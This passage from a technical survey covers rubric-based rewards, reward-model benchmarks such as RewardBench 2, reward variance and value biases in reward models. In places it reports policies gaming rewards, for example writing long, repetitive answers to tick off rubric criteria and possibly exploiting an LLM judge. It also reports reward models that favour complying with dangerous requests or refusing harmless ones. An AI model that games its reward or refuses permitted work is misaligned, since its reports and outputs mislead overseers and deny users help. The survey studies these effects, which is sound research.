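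The prompt does not mention honesty or kindness. A judge using it would have to interpret helpfulness to the widower's family as either comfort or candour, and its score would not show which interpretation it used.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric, a list of written criteria for an answer, makes such choices explicit. Researchers first used rubrics mainly to test models. HealthBench, for example, contains 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics to produce rewards for reinforcement learning, and much of the later work builds on theirs.

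They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer. A language model used each question and its reference answer to write criteria, 7.5 per question on average, and labeled each criterion by importance. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. An essential criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents. An important one requires it to explain why doctors first correct only part of the deficit. Optional criteria cover useful extras, and "pitfalls" describe likely mistakes.

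The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula combined the verdicts. In the other, it received all the criteria at once and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, and the table uses it for all three rubric methods. The table's results are for 1,000 HealthBench prompts held out from training.

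| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no criteria | 23.9% |
| Judge's score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The largest gain came from giving the judge anything specific to look for. A reference answer alone added nearly eight points, and criteria that a model wrote without one did no better. Combining the two added about four more points and matched the human-written criteria. A community might therefore do well to write good answers to a few thousand prompts, have a model derive criteria from them, and let members correct the criteria.

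The main weakness of this evidence is that GPT-4o-mini also applied the benchmark's criteria in the tests, so the policy may have learned to produce responses that this particular judge scores highly. However, scores also rose by up to 7%, relative to training on the judge's score alone, on a multiple-choice science test, where the judge's biases matter much less. Medicine and science also have reference answers that experts mostly accept, but nobody has an equivalent for the father's case.

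Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics help weaker judges. With Qwen-7B as the judge in training, the policy scored 26.7% with a rubric and 22.0% without, but with Qwen-14B the difference was negligible. This suggests that rubrics could help groups that can only afford a small judge, though the benefit may depend on the model.

According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers now also use rubrics in mathematics, to penalize bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

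### From verdicts to a reward

When the judge checks criteria separately, each call covers a single one-sentence criterion. In a prompt reproduced in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge is told to give an explanation and a true or false verdict. Under the same prompt, an answer must satisfy every part of a criterion, but it need not include every example listed after "such as". Many verdicts depend on small rules like these, so a community should read them as carefully as the criteria.

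The software then combines the verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues use a formula in which desirable properties have positive weights and faults have negative ones:

reward = (positive weights of criteria met + sizes of negative weights for faults avoided) ÷ sum of the sizes of all weights

A rubric for the question about the father might look like this, with the verdicts for an answer that suggests talking about the wedding:

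| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Advises nothing that involves stating a falsehood | 5 | Met |
| Warns that hearing of the death again may cause fresh grief | 3 | Not met |
| Offers words the person could actually say | 2 | Met |
| Insists that one approach is right for every family | −2 | Depends on the answer |

The sizes of the weights add up to 12. The answer earns 5 + 2 points for the criteria it meets. If it avoids the fault, it earns another 2, for a reward of 9/12, or 0.75. If it commits the fault, its reward is 7/12, or 0.58. A blank answer would also get 7/12, with 5 points for not advising a falsehood and 2 for not insisting on anything.

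*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a formula in which faults cost points but avoiding them earns none, so an answer would not get the 2 points for insisting on nothing. Its instruction-following runs, though, switched off the penalties and made every criterion required. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, is stricter, because a confirmed fault cancels all the credit from the positive criteria. Under that rule, the rubric part of the reward would be 7/10 for an answer that avoids the fault and 0 for one that commits it.

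Under the strictest common rule, all or nothing, an answer gets 1 if it satisfies the whole rubric and 0 otherwise. The wedding answer gets 0 in both cases because it never mentions grief. This rule discards a lot of information, yet it can work better in training. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for following complex instructions. All or nothing scored 58.1, the share of criteria met 53.6, and an equal mix of the two 55.7. The paper suggests that partial credit can lead a policy to meet only some of the criteria, and that errors in individual verdicts add noise. The benchmark also passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, which favours a reward with the same rule.

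All-or-nothing scoring may give few answers any reward, a problem that *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls sparsity. If a policy meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently, it passes a three-criterion rubric in about half its answers but a ten-criterion one in only about one in nine. If every answer in a GRPO group fails, the policy gets no signal from that group. When values conflict, the problem can be permanent. If one criterion requires telling the father the full truth and another requires sparing him fresh grief, perhaps no answer can satisfy both, and the policy will never get a signal from that prompt. With weights, the community at least has to decide which failure is worse.

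### Required and optional criteria in Rufus-Air

The instruction-following stage of Rufus-Air used the all-or-nothing rule. Chang and colleagues built two datasets for it with the help of a large open-weight model. The first has 14,000 prompts, each with two to six constraints on form, such as a number of paragraphs or a required word, and a Python function checks every constraint. The second has 13,000 conversations in which a model playing the user tries to make the assistant fail by revising requests or adding distractions. The conversations average 2.7 criteria each. Python code checks the criteria it can, and an LLM judge checks the rest. For example, the judge might check whether a recipe suggestion takes account of a shellfish allergy the user mentioned in the first message.

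After 90 training steps, the policy's score had risen from 31.1 to 55.8 on Multi-challenge, a test of keeping track of instructions over a long conversation. Scores on three other instruction-following tests rose by 4 to 17 points. Chang and colleagues saw no serious exploitation of the judge. They attribute this to the task being close to what the policy could already do, which left little opportunity for exploitation.

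The rubrics covered only what an answer had to do. Average response length fell from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600 during training, because padding earned no reward and sometimes broke a constraint. When the team added optional criteria, bringing the total to around ten per prompt, the policy began writing long, repetitive answers aimed at meeting as many criteria as possible.

This seems to conflict with an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, in which a policy trained only on essential criteria scored 34.9% on HealthBench and one trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2%. The likely explanation is that HealthBench gives credit for completeness, so a policy that covers more points scores well even if its answers ramble. A carer who asks one painful question late at night may want a shorter answer. If a community's rubric lists every consideration its members think worth mentioning, the resulting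 model will probably mention all of them.

The team discarded any conversation for which the larger model failed to satisfy the whole rubric in four attempts, because they thought the task was probably impossible. If someone reused the method with a charter, this filter would tend to remove the prompts on which the charter's principles conflict.

### Adding an overall score

Criteria judged one by one can miss how an answer works as a whole. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, a study from May 2026, combined three scores, each between 0 and 1:

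reward = (rubric score + code score + α × overall score) ÷ (2 + α)

GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric from the prompt alone, before training starts. A smaller open-weight model then scores each criterion 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The code score is the share of checkable constraints, such as word limits, that the answer satisfies. For the overall score, the same smaller model marks the answer out of 10 without seeing the rubric. The team lowered the factor α steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps because they expected the answers in a group to become similar in general quality during training. They did not test other schedules.

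If the answer to the father's question gets a rubric score of 0.7, a code score of 1 for staying within a word limit, and an overall score of 0.8, its reward at the start is (0.7 + 1 + 0.8) ÷ 3, or 0.83. The word limit alone counts as much as the entire rubric. That may suit office writing, but a community would probably not want brevity to count as much as honesty and kindness together. If a prompt has no checkable constraints, the code score is left out.

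The team trained a 7B reasoning model several times, changing only the reward, to see what each part contributes. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about form, and an LLM judge scores WritingBench.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
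| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

On writing, the rubric helped far more than the overall score, and combining the two gained only half a point over the rubric alone, about the size of the variation between runs. The ready-made Skywork reward model did about as well as the rubric on writing. Skywork did not improve the score on IFEval, where the rubric's advantage over it was clearest, but it raised the score on IFBench, another instruction-following test, from 13.4 to 17.9. The overall score was more useful for ranking existing answers. Adding it to the rubric raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, from 77.0 to 84.7.

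Weng and colleagues also measured how consistent the judged scores were. They took 100 prompts with checkable constraints and 16 fixed answers to each, and scored every answer ten times. Without the code score, an answer's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time, so the same text would sometimes have been reinforced and sometimes discouraged. Adding the code score reduced this to 11.8%. Code cannot check answers to most questions about values, so the rewards for those answers may be at least as unstable as the rewards measured here without the code score.

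The team also did not divide advantages by the group's spread, because that would discard information in the size of the gaps between their graded rewards. Chang and colleagues tested that choice in Rufus-Air's web-search stage, where an LLM judge also set the reward. The run without the division had the higher held-out score at every matched check. Its scores ranged from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with the division.

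Judging also slows training. One training step timed by Weng and colleagues took 313 seconds when simple rules computed the rewards. With their main judge, it took 563 seconds when scoring waited for all the answers, and 449 seconds when scoring and answer generation overlapped. With a faster judge, it took 337 seconds. Every run with a judge also needed 16 GPUs beyond the 16 used for training.

A proprietary model wrote the rubrics, and a community may not want such a model to write its moral criteria. When the team used a large open-weight model instead, RewardBench 2 accuracy with the full reward fell only from 85.1 to 84.5. They did not repeat the training with the open-weight model's rubrics.

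### What written criteria offer a community

Members of a community can argue about criteria before training. The two readings of honesty in the father's case can become two rubric lines, "states nothing false" and "does not leave him with a false belief", and a vote can decide which of them counts. After training, the stored verdicts show which line lowered an answer's score. If the group changes a weight from 3 to 5, it can recompute every stored reward without calling the judge again. A reward model offers nothing comparable, because its trade-offs are spread over billions of parameters and changing them requires new comparisons.

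This transparency depends on checking criteria separately. When the judge is given the whole rubric and returns one score, as in the version that Gunjal and colleagues found more effective, nobody can tell how much each criterion counted. Checking criteria separately may therefore lower performance somewhat, but a community that wants its members to be able to challenge a reward has good reason to accept that.

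The number of criteria is another obstacle. The medical dataset alone contains about 155,000, which would take around 430 hours to read at ten seconds each. A single list for all prompts would be short enough for everyone to read, but in the experiments a fixed list did worse than criteria written for each prompt because it missed what each question required. That list had only four generic items, such as being correct and concise, so a carefully written charter might do better. Members will probably agree on principles, let a model turn them into criteria for each prompt, and read a sample of those criteria.

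A rubric also covers only the criteria someone wrote down. An answer to the father's question could meet all of them and still sound impersonal. Someone writing a rubric has to foresee that problem, but a reward model could learn it from the choices of people comparing two answers, who would notice the tone even if none of them could have named the problem in advance.

Predicting a model's mistakes seems to be especially hard. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfalls from their rubrics made no difference, as the score was 37.2% either way. They suggest that a model struggles to guess which mistakes a policy will make. The template may have contributed, since it required each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and many pitfalls therefore repeated a positive criterion in reverse. Mahmoud and colleagues used no negatively weighted criteria in their experiments,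 and judges without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one.

A community can look for missing criteria by training briefly, reading the highest-scoring answers and adding a rubric line for anything its members dislike. An overall score covers some of the gaps from the start, but that score reflects the judge's own idea of a good answer.

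## Benchmarks that test reward models

A group may have several candidates for its reward, such as a ready-made Skywork model, its own reward model and a judge with a rubric. Trying each one in a full training run takes a lot of compute. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 such runs with an eight-billion-parameter policy, each using 16 GPUs for two days. Testing an eight-billion-parameter reward model on the paper's benchmark, a fixed collection of prompts and answers, takes about eight minutes. The benchmark score is useful for choosing a reward only if it predicts how well the trained policy will perform.

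### The basic test

In the simplest benchmarks, each item consists of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model scores the two answers separately and passes if the better answer gets the higher score. Accuracy is the percentage of items passed, so random scoring would get about 50%. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the scores don't need a zero point shared across prompts. The size of the gap doesn't matter either, so scores of 7.01 and 7.00 pass just as scores of 9 and 2 do.

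*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) turned this test into a public leaderboard. Until then, developers had mostly checked reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets, where accuracy reaches at most roughly 60% to 70% because the annotators disagree. For a cleaner test, Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other.

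| Category | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers the prompt | In most pairs, reads well but misses the point of the prompt |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code, or a person's solution to a mathematics problem | Code with a bug, or a model's wrong solution |

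The older preference datasets also counted toward the overall score, at half weight. ArmoRM, the top model in the 2024 paper, scored about 97% on both Chat and Reasoning but 74% on those older sets.

Reward models failed on the safety pairs in two opposite ways. UltraRM-13B scored the refusal higher for only 18% of dangerous requests, while Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored the helpful answer higher for only 42% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. Training a policy against UltraRM-13B would tend to make it too willing to comply with dangerous requests, and training it against Qwen1.5-14B-Chat would tend to make it refuse harmless ones.

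The benchmark soon became too easy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports a score of 95.0 for INF-ORM-70B, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists five other models between 91.8 and 93.6. Many of the chat pairs compared a strong model's response with a weak model's, so the better one was easy to identify. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) says the design also favours reward models trained on preferences that GPT-4 generated. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, and they suspect that those developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark.

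### One right answer and three wrong ones

The Allen Institute for AI, which had built the first benchmark, released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people typed into chatbots. The first version reused prompts from popular tests of language models. If the same prompts test the reward model and later the policy, the two scores may agree for that reason alone. The team therefore checked the new prompts against twenty common tests and found no overlap.

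Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes only if it scores the right answer highest. The final score is the unweighted average over six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements | Two language models, which had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program |
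| Mathematics | 183 | They reach a wrong result | A majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the model should decline | GPT-4o with written rubrics; the team checked half |
| Focus | 495 | They drift from the question | The way the team generated them |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several others are right | The team, with help from AI models |

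Much of the work went into filtering. For Factuality, the team collected ordinary answers and also told models to write answers with subtle errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. For Focus, a language model altered each prompt slightly, and the answers to the altered prompts served as the wrong answers to the original.

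Every Safety item compares one answer that declines, at least in part, with three that comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals would therefore get a perfect score in this domain. The first RewardBench guarded against this by including 250 harmless prompts that should be answered.

The Ties domain uses prompts with several correct answers, which a good reward model should score about equally. "Name a color of the rainbow," for example, has seven. The domain score has two parts. The first requires every correct answer to score above every incorrect one. The second requires the gap between correct and incorrect answers to be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct ones. Suppose red scores 5.0, green 4.6, violet 4.2 and brown 1.0. These scores pass both parts, because brown is 3.2 points below violet while the correct answers differ by only 0.8. If violet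 scored 1.5, it would still score above brown, but the correct answers would differ by 3.5 points and the scores would fail the second part.

Training on such a reward model would steer the policy toward red for no good reason. Advice has the same problem, since a community might accept several quite different replies to the question about the widowed father and would not want the reward to favor one by accident. The community could reuse the Ties format for its own test if its members could agree on which replies are acceptable.

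### How much of the drop comes from the format

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. Part of the drop comes from having four answers per item. *RM-OPD* (2026) treats each item as three comparisons, all of which the model must get right. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model that gets 90% of pairs right would get all three right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. Its score would fall 17 points with no change in the model or in the difficulty of the pairs.

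The three comparisons are not independent, though, because they all involve the same right answer. A reward model that underrates this answer may fail all three at once, so the true effect is probably smaller than 17 points. If scores were random, three independent comparisons would all favor the right answer 12.5% of the time, but the right answer has the highest of four random scores 25% of the time. Chance accuracy falls from 50% with two answers to 25% with four, which leaves more room between guessing and a good score.

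Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an older Skywork model, scored 93.1 on the first benchmark and 73.1 on the second. Cubing 0.931 gives about 81%, so the format could explain up to 12 points of the 20-point drop. At least eight would then come from harder material. The domain scores suggest that this material is in Mathematics and Precise instruction following, where the model scored 62.8 and 42.5, compared with 96.2 on Focus and 93.3 on Safety.

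### Choosing answers and training a policy

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model to improve a policy's answers without further training the policy. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt from an early version of Tülu 3 8B. The prompts came from seven standard tests, mostly of mathematics, code, knowledge and reasoning. Across the reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

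That is a strong result, though it was helped somewhat by how much the reward models varied in quality, since it is easy to tell a terrible model from a good one. Scores on Focus and Ties were less predictive than the others, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills.

The results were different in the 17 training runs, which all used PPO and started from the same early version of Tülu 3. This starting model averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests, and a version trained with DPO on similar comparisons averaged 60.3.

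| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

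A very low benchmark score predicted a bad outcome, but above about 50, a higher score did not lead to a better policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but it raised the policy's score by just 0.4 points.

The mismatch in the last row is surprisingly small, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and they advise groups to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. A group training Apertus would then build its reward model on Apertus.

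This evidence comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models, and the rule has at least one exception. Rufus-Air's chat scores rose even though its policy and its Skywork reward model came from different families.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reward variance to explain why a more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. Reward variance measures how far apart the rewards are among answers the policy is likely to write. Suppose one reward model gives four answers about the father 8, 7, 6 and 5, and another gives them 6.53, 6.51, 6.49 and 6.47. Both rank the answers identically, so any accuracy test would treat them alike. The variance is 1.25 for the first and 0.0005 for the second. If the training software does not divide by the group's spread, the second produces tiny advantages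 and the policy hardly changes.

A developer could fix this example by multiplying the second model's scores by 50. It is harder to fix a reward model that scores excellent answers far above gibberish but gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes. Multiplying all its scores would not change that pattern.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit grows as the variance shrinks, in proportion to

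1 ÷ (cube root of the reward variance)

so a thousandfold smaller variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. The limit applies to the reward used in training and also to the true quality it stands for. They then prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The second can be fast if it places one good answer far above all the others, because the policy then moves quickly toward that answer. This second proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, which no real language model has.

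They also tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward, so they could measure real improvement exactly. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing its rankings. The table shows four of the six, with all rewards on a common scale.

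| Reward model | Accuracy on dataset answers | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained on dataset answers | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The reward model that ranked answers perfectly raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the perfect but slow model, and the sample was only six reward models. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

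Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where the gains from an inaccurate reward level off sooner and can reverse. Best-of-N selection also depends on accuracy, because it uses only the reward model's ranking of the responses. This helps explain why RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-16 results much better than training results.

GRPO usually divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which would cancel a uniform shrinkage like the sixth model's, so the result applies most directly to training without that division. Razin and colleagues report that the practical lessons still held with GRPO.

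Their table shows that a test made of dataset answers would rank the third reward model above the first, even though the first is better at ranking this policy's answers. Public benchmarks may misrank reward models in the same way, because they also consist of answers collected in advance, mostly from other models. A group could check for this by sampling answers from the policy it intends to train, having members compare some of them, and looking at how widely the candidate reward model's scores vary.

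Two papers from 2026 found similar gaps between benchmark results and training results. *R-Align* compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored similarly on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three reward models did about equally well at best-of-N selection, but two of them soon made the policy worse under PPO.

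### The leaders in late 2026

Other general benchmarks cover weaknesses that RewardBench 2 does not isolate. RM-Bench includes each right and wrong answer in three styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. Its hard comparisons pair a right answer with a wrong one in a showier style. JudgeBench contains difficult questions with objectively correct answers. PPE has one part based on correctness and another that measures agreement with people's votes when comparing chatbot answers.

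*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) compares many open reward models and a few language models.

| Model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 76.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 64.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 65.9 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 62.2 |
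| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge | 64.7 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 67.3 |

The Skywork model that Rufus-Air used led on every benchmark in the comparison. It scored 78.2 on RewardBench 2, while the combined reward that Weng and colleagues built scored 85.1. The language models in the comparison date from 2024, so it doesn't show how well current ones would do. AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a Stanford record covering 188 models, lists RewardBench 2 as not yet saturated.

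RM-Bench leaves less room for improvement. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model got only 42% of the hard comparisons right, which is below chance, so style often outweighed correctness. The experimental eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, also trained on the swapped pairs, got 93.5% of the hard comparisons right and averaged 96.0 overall.

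One benchmark score isn't enough to judge a reward model. QRM-Gemma-2-27B was the highest-ranked dedicated reward model on RewardBench 2 in June 2025, but it matched people's votes only 52% of the time. Even the leader matched them about 71% of the time. People would probably split on some of the pairs these models missed, and one recorded vote per pair isn't enough to distinguish those cases from the models' mistakes.

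### Who decided which answer was better

Programs, language models and the research team supplied the labels in RewardBench 2, and no domain records what a group of people preferred. Malik and colleagues avoided preference labels because they considered them subjective and did not want to favour particular groups. When they adapted an existing list of requests that models should decline, they left out categories over which people still disagree, including "subjective matters" and requests that treat the model as a person.

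They also removed conflicts between good qualities. In Precise instruction following, a poor answer might obey the rule while an excellent one breaks it, and the team saw no clear way to say which is better. So they took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, to keep quality roughly equal, and dropped the rules that damaged the writing most. This makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves the benchmark with few of the trade-offs a community would care about. The question about the father, which sets honesty against kindness, would be hard to fit into it. If someone labeled the wedding answer correct and three others wrong, the result would measure agreement with that person.

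Such cases are common when people rate answers for themselves. Wang and colleagues looked at two datasets with repeated human judgements. In one, 43% of answers received helpfulness ratings at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. In the other, annotators preferred opposite answers overall in 46% of pairs. They fully agreed on harmlessness 87% of the time, which may be one reason benchmarks can cover refusals so easily.

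Models that score higher on the first RewardBench also tend to answer moral questions more accurately. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compared RewardBench scores with accuracy on three sets of safety and ethics questions, such as whether a character in a short story follows or breaks a social norm. The rank correlation was 0.80 across 24 models, but 0.48 among the 13 dedicated reward models, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few models. The questions are in English, and because they have labelled right answers, they test widely shared norms more than disputed ones.

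The same study found that prompt wording can matter more than a reward model's ability to judge the subject. INF-ORM-70B picked the acceptable action in 39% of carefully matched everyday moral cases when the prompt was generic, and in 99.6% when the prompt stated the task. A community that wrote its own test pairs without trying several prompt wordings could easily reject a good reward model.

Researchers have begun to build more specific tests. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists benchmarks for instruction following, retrieval and agents, and criticises an earlier legal benchmark because only language models had judged which answers were better. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks measure correctness or general usefulness and neglect differences between users.

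A reward model's score on a test of individual preferences may not predict how well the model works in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow such preferences, and compares the resulting rankings with the models' downstream performance. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for PPO. Two personalised tests based on Chatbot Arena and PRISM did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The 0.87 from RewardBench 2 is a different kind of correlation, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a group writing a test of its own values has little reason to expect one that high.

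## Value biases in reward models and judges

Reward models and LLM judges can score well on public benchmarks and still favour particular values, because those benchmarks mostly avoid questions on which reasonable people differ.

Some biases are substantive, such as a tendency to score independence above family ties. Others are superficial and depend on something unrelated to content, such as an answer's length. Suppose a reward model scores advice to tell the widowed father the truth above advice to talk about the wedding. If it does so regardless of the answers' length, it probably favours candour. If padding the wedding answer reverses the order, the preference was due to length.

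Almost everyone would call a surface habit an error, so researchers measure it by changing one feature and keeping the content fixed. Whether a leaning is an error depends on whose values are used as the standard. Even scoring two answers as a tie is a value judgment, because it treats them as equally good. Researchers therefore measure leanings by comparing a model with other models or with groups of people.

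### Scoring every one-word answer

The most detailed evidence of a substantive leaning comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by Christian, Thompson and colleagues. They used exhaustive token search, which has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and then ranks the tokens by score. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

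To test whether this pattern was general, the team took ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, and wrote 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary for every version would have taken too much computation, so they scored only 263 words from a dictionary that psychologists use. The dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

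The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers about the best thing than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect what the words mean. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

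The difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models is moderate, and they still have a lot in common. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they also scored love and friendship highly.

The results for a second dictionary, of moral terms, were harder to interpret. As answers about the best thing, words about authority and fairness ranked higher in the Llama-based models, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in the Gemma-based models. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as answers about the best thing also ranked them higher as answers about the worst thing. A difference in values can't explain both rankings, but one family may simply give such words higher scores whatever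 the question.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues then examined the underlying language models, before any reward training. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 of the dictionary's nouns, and found the same split in both the base versions and the versions trained to follow instructions.

To compare the families across all the tokens they share, the team gave each token a score:

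score = average of the two probabilities × ln(Llama's probability ÷ Gemma's probability)

If Llama gives a word a probability of 0.6 and Gemma gives it 0.2, the score is 0.4 × ln 3, or about 0.44. A junk token with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 has the same ratio but scores only 0.0002, so tokens that neither model is likely to write don't dominate the results. For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of a formatting mark. The team repeated this for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

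To test whether human comparisons would remove the difference, the team trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The amount of data mattered much more than its source. With 77,000 of Skywork's pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, tested in several sizes, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap.

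In two other cases, large amounts of training data did not remove the differences. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based model did, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others. Two published reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a training objective that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its biases too.

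One-word answers suit this kind of study because the search finds the true highest-scoring token without relying on sampling. Holding the data constant isolates the base model as the cause. But these results are much weaker evidence of how a reward model would score a 200-word reply to the father's family. A preference for "love" or "freedom" doesn't settle whether to tell him the truth, since a person might tell him out of love. A long answer can also appeal to both values, and its score depends on how it does so. The earlier work found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, which are still far shorter than advice. The team also did not train a policy against these reward models, so the size of the effect on a finished model is unknown.

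### Political and cultural leanings

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used seven open reward models to score every answer option in American opinion surveys. She converted the scores to percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from closest to least close match tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with lower levels of formal education.

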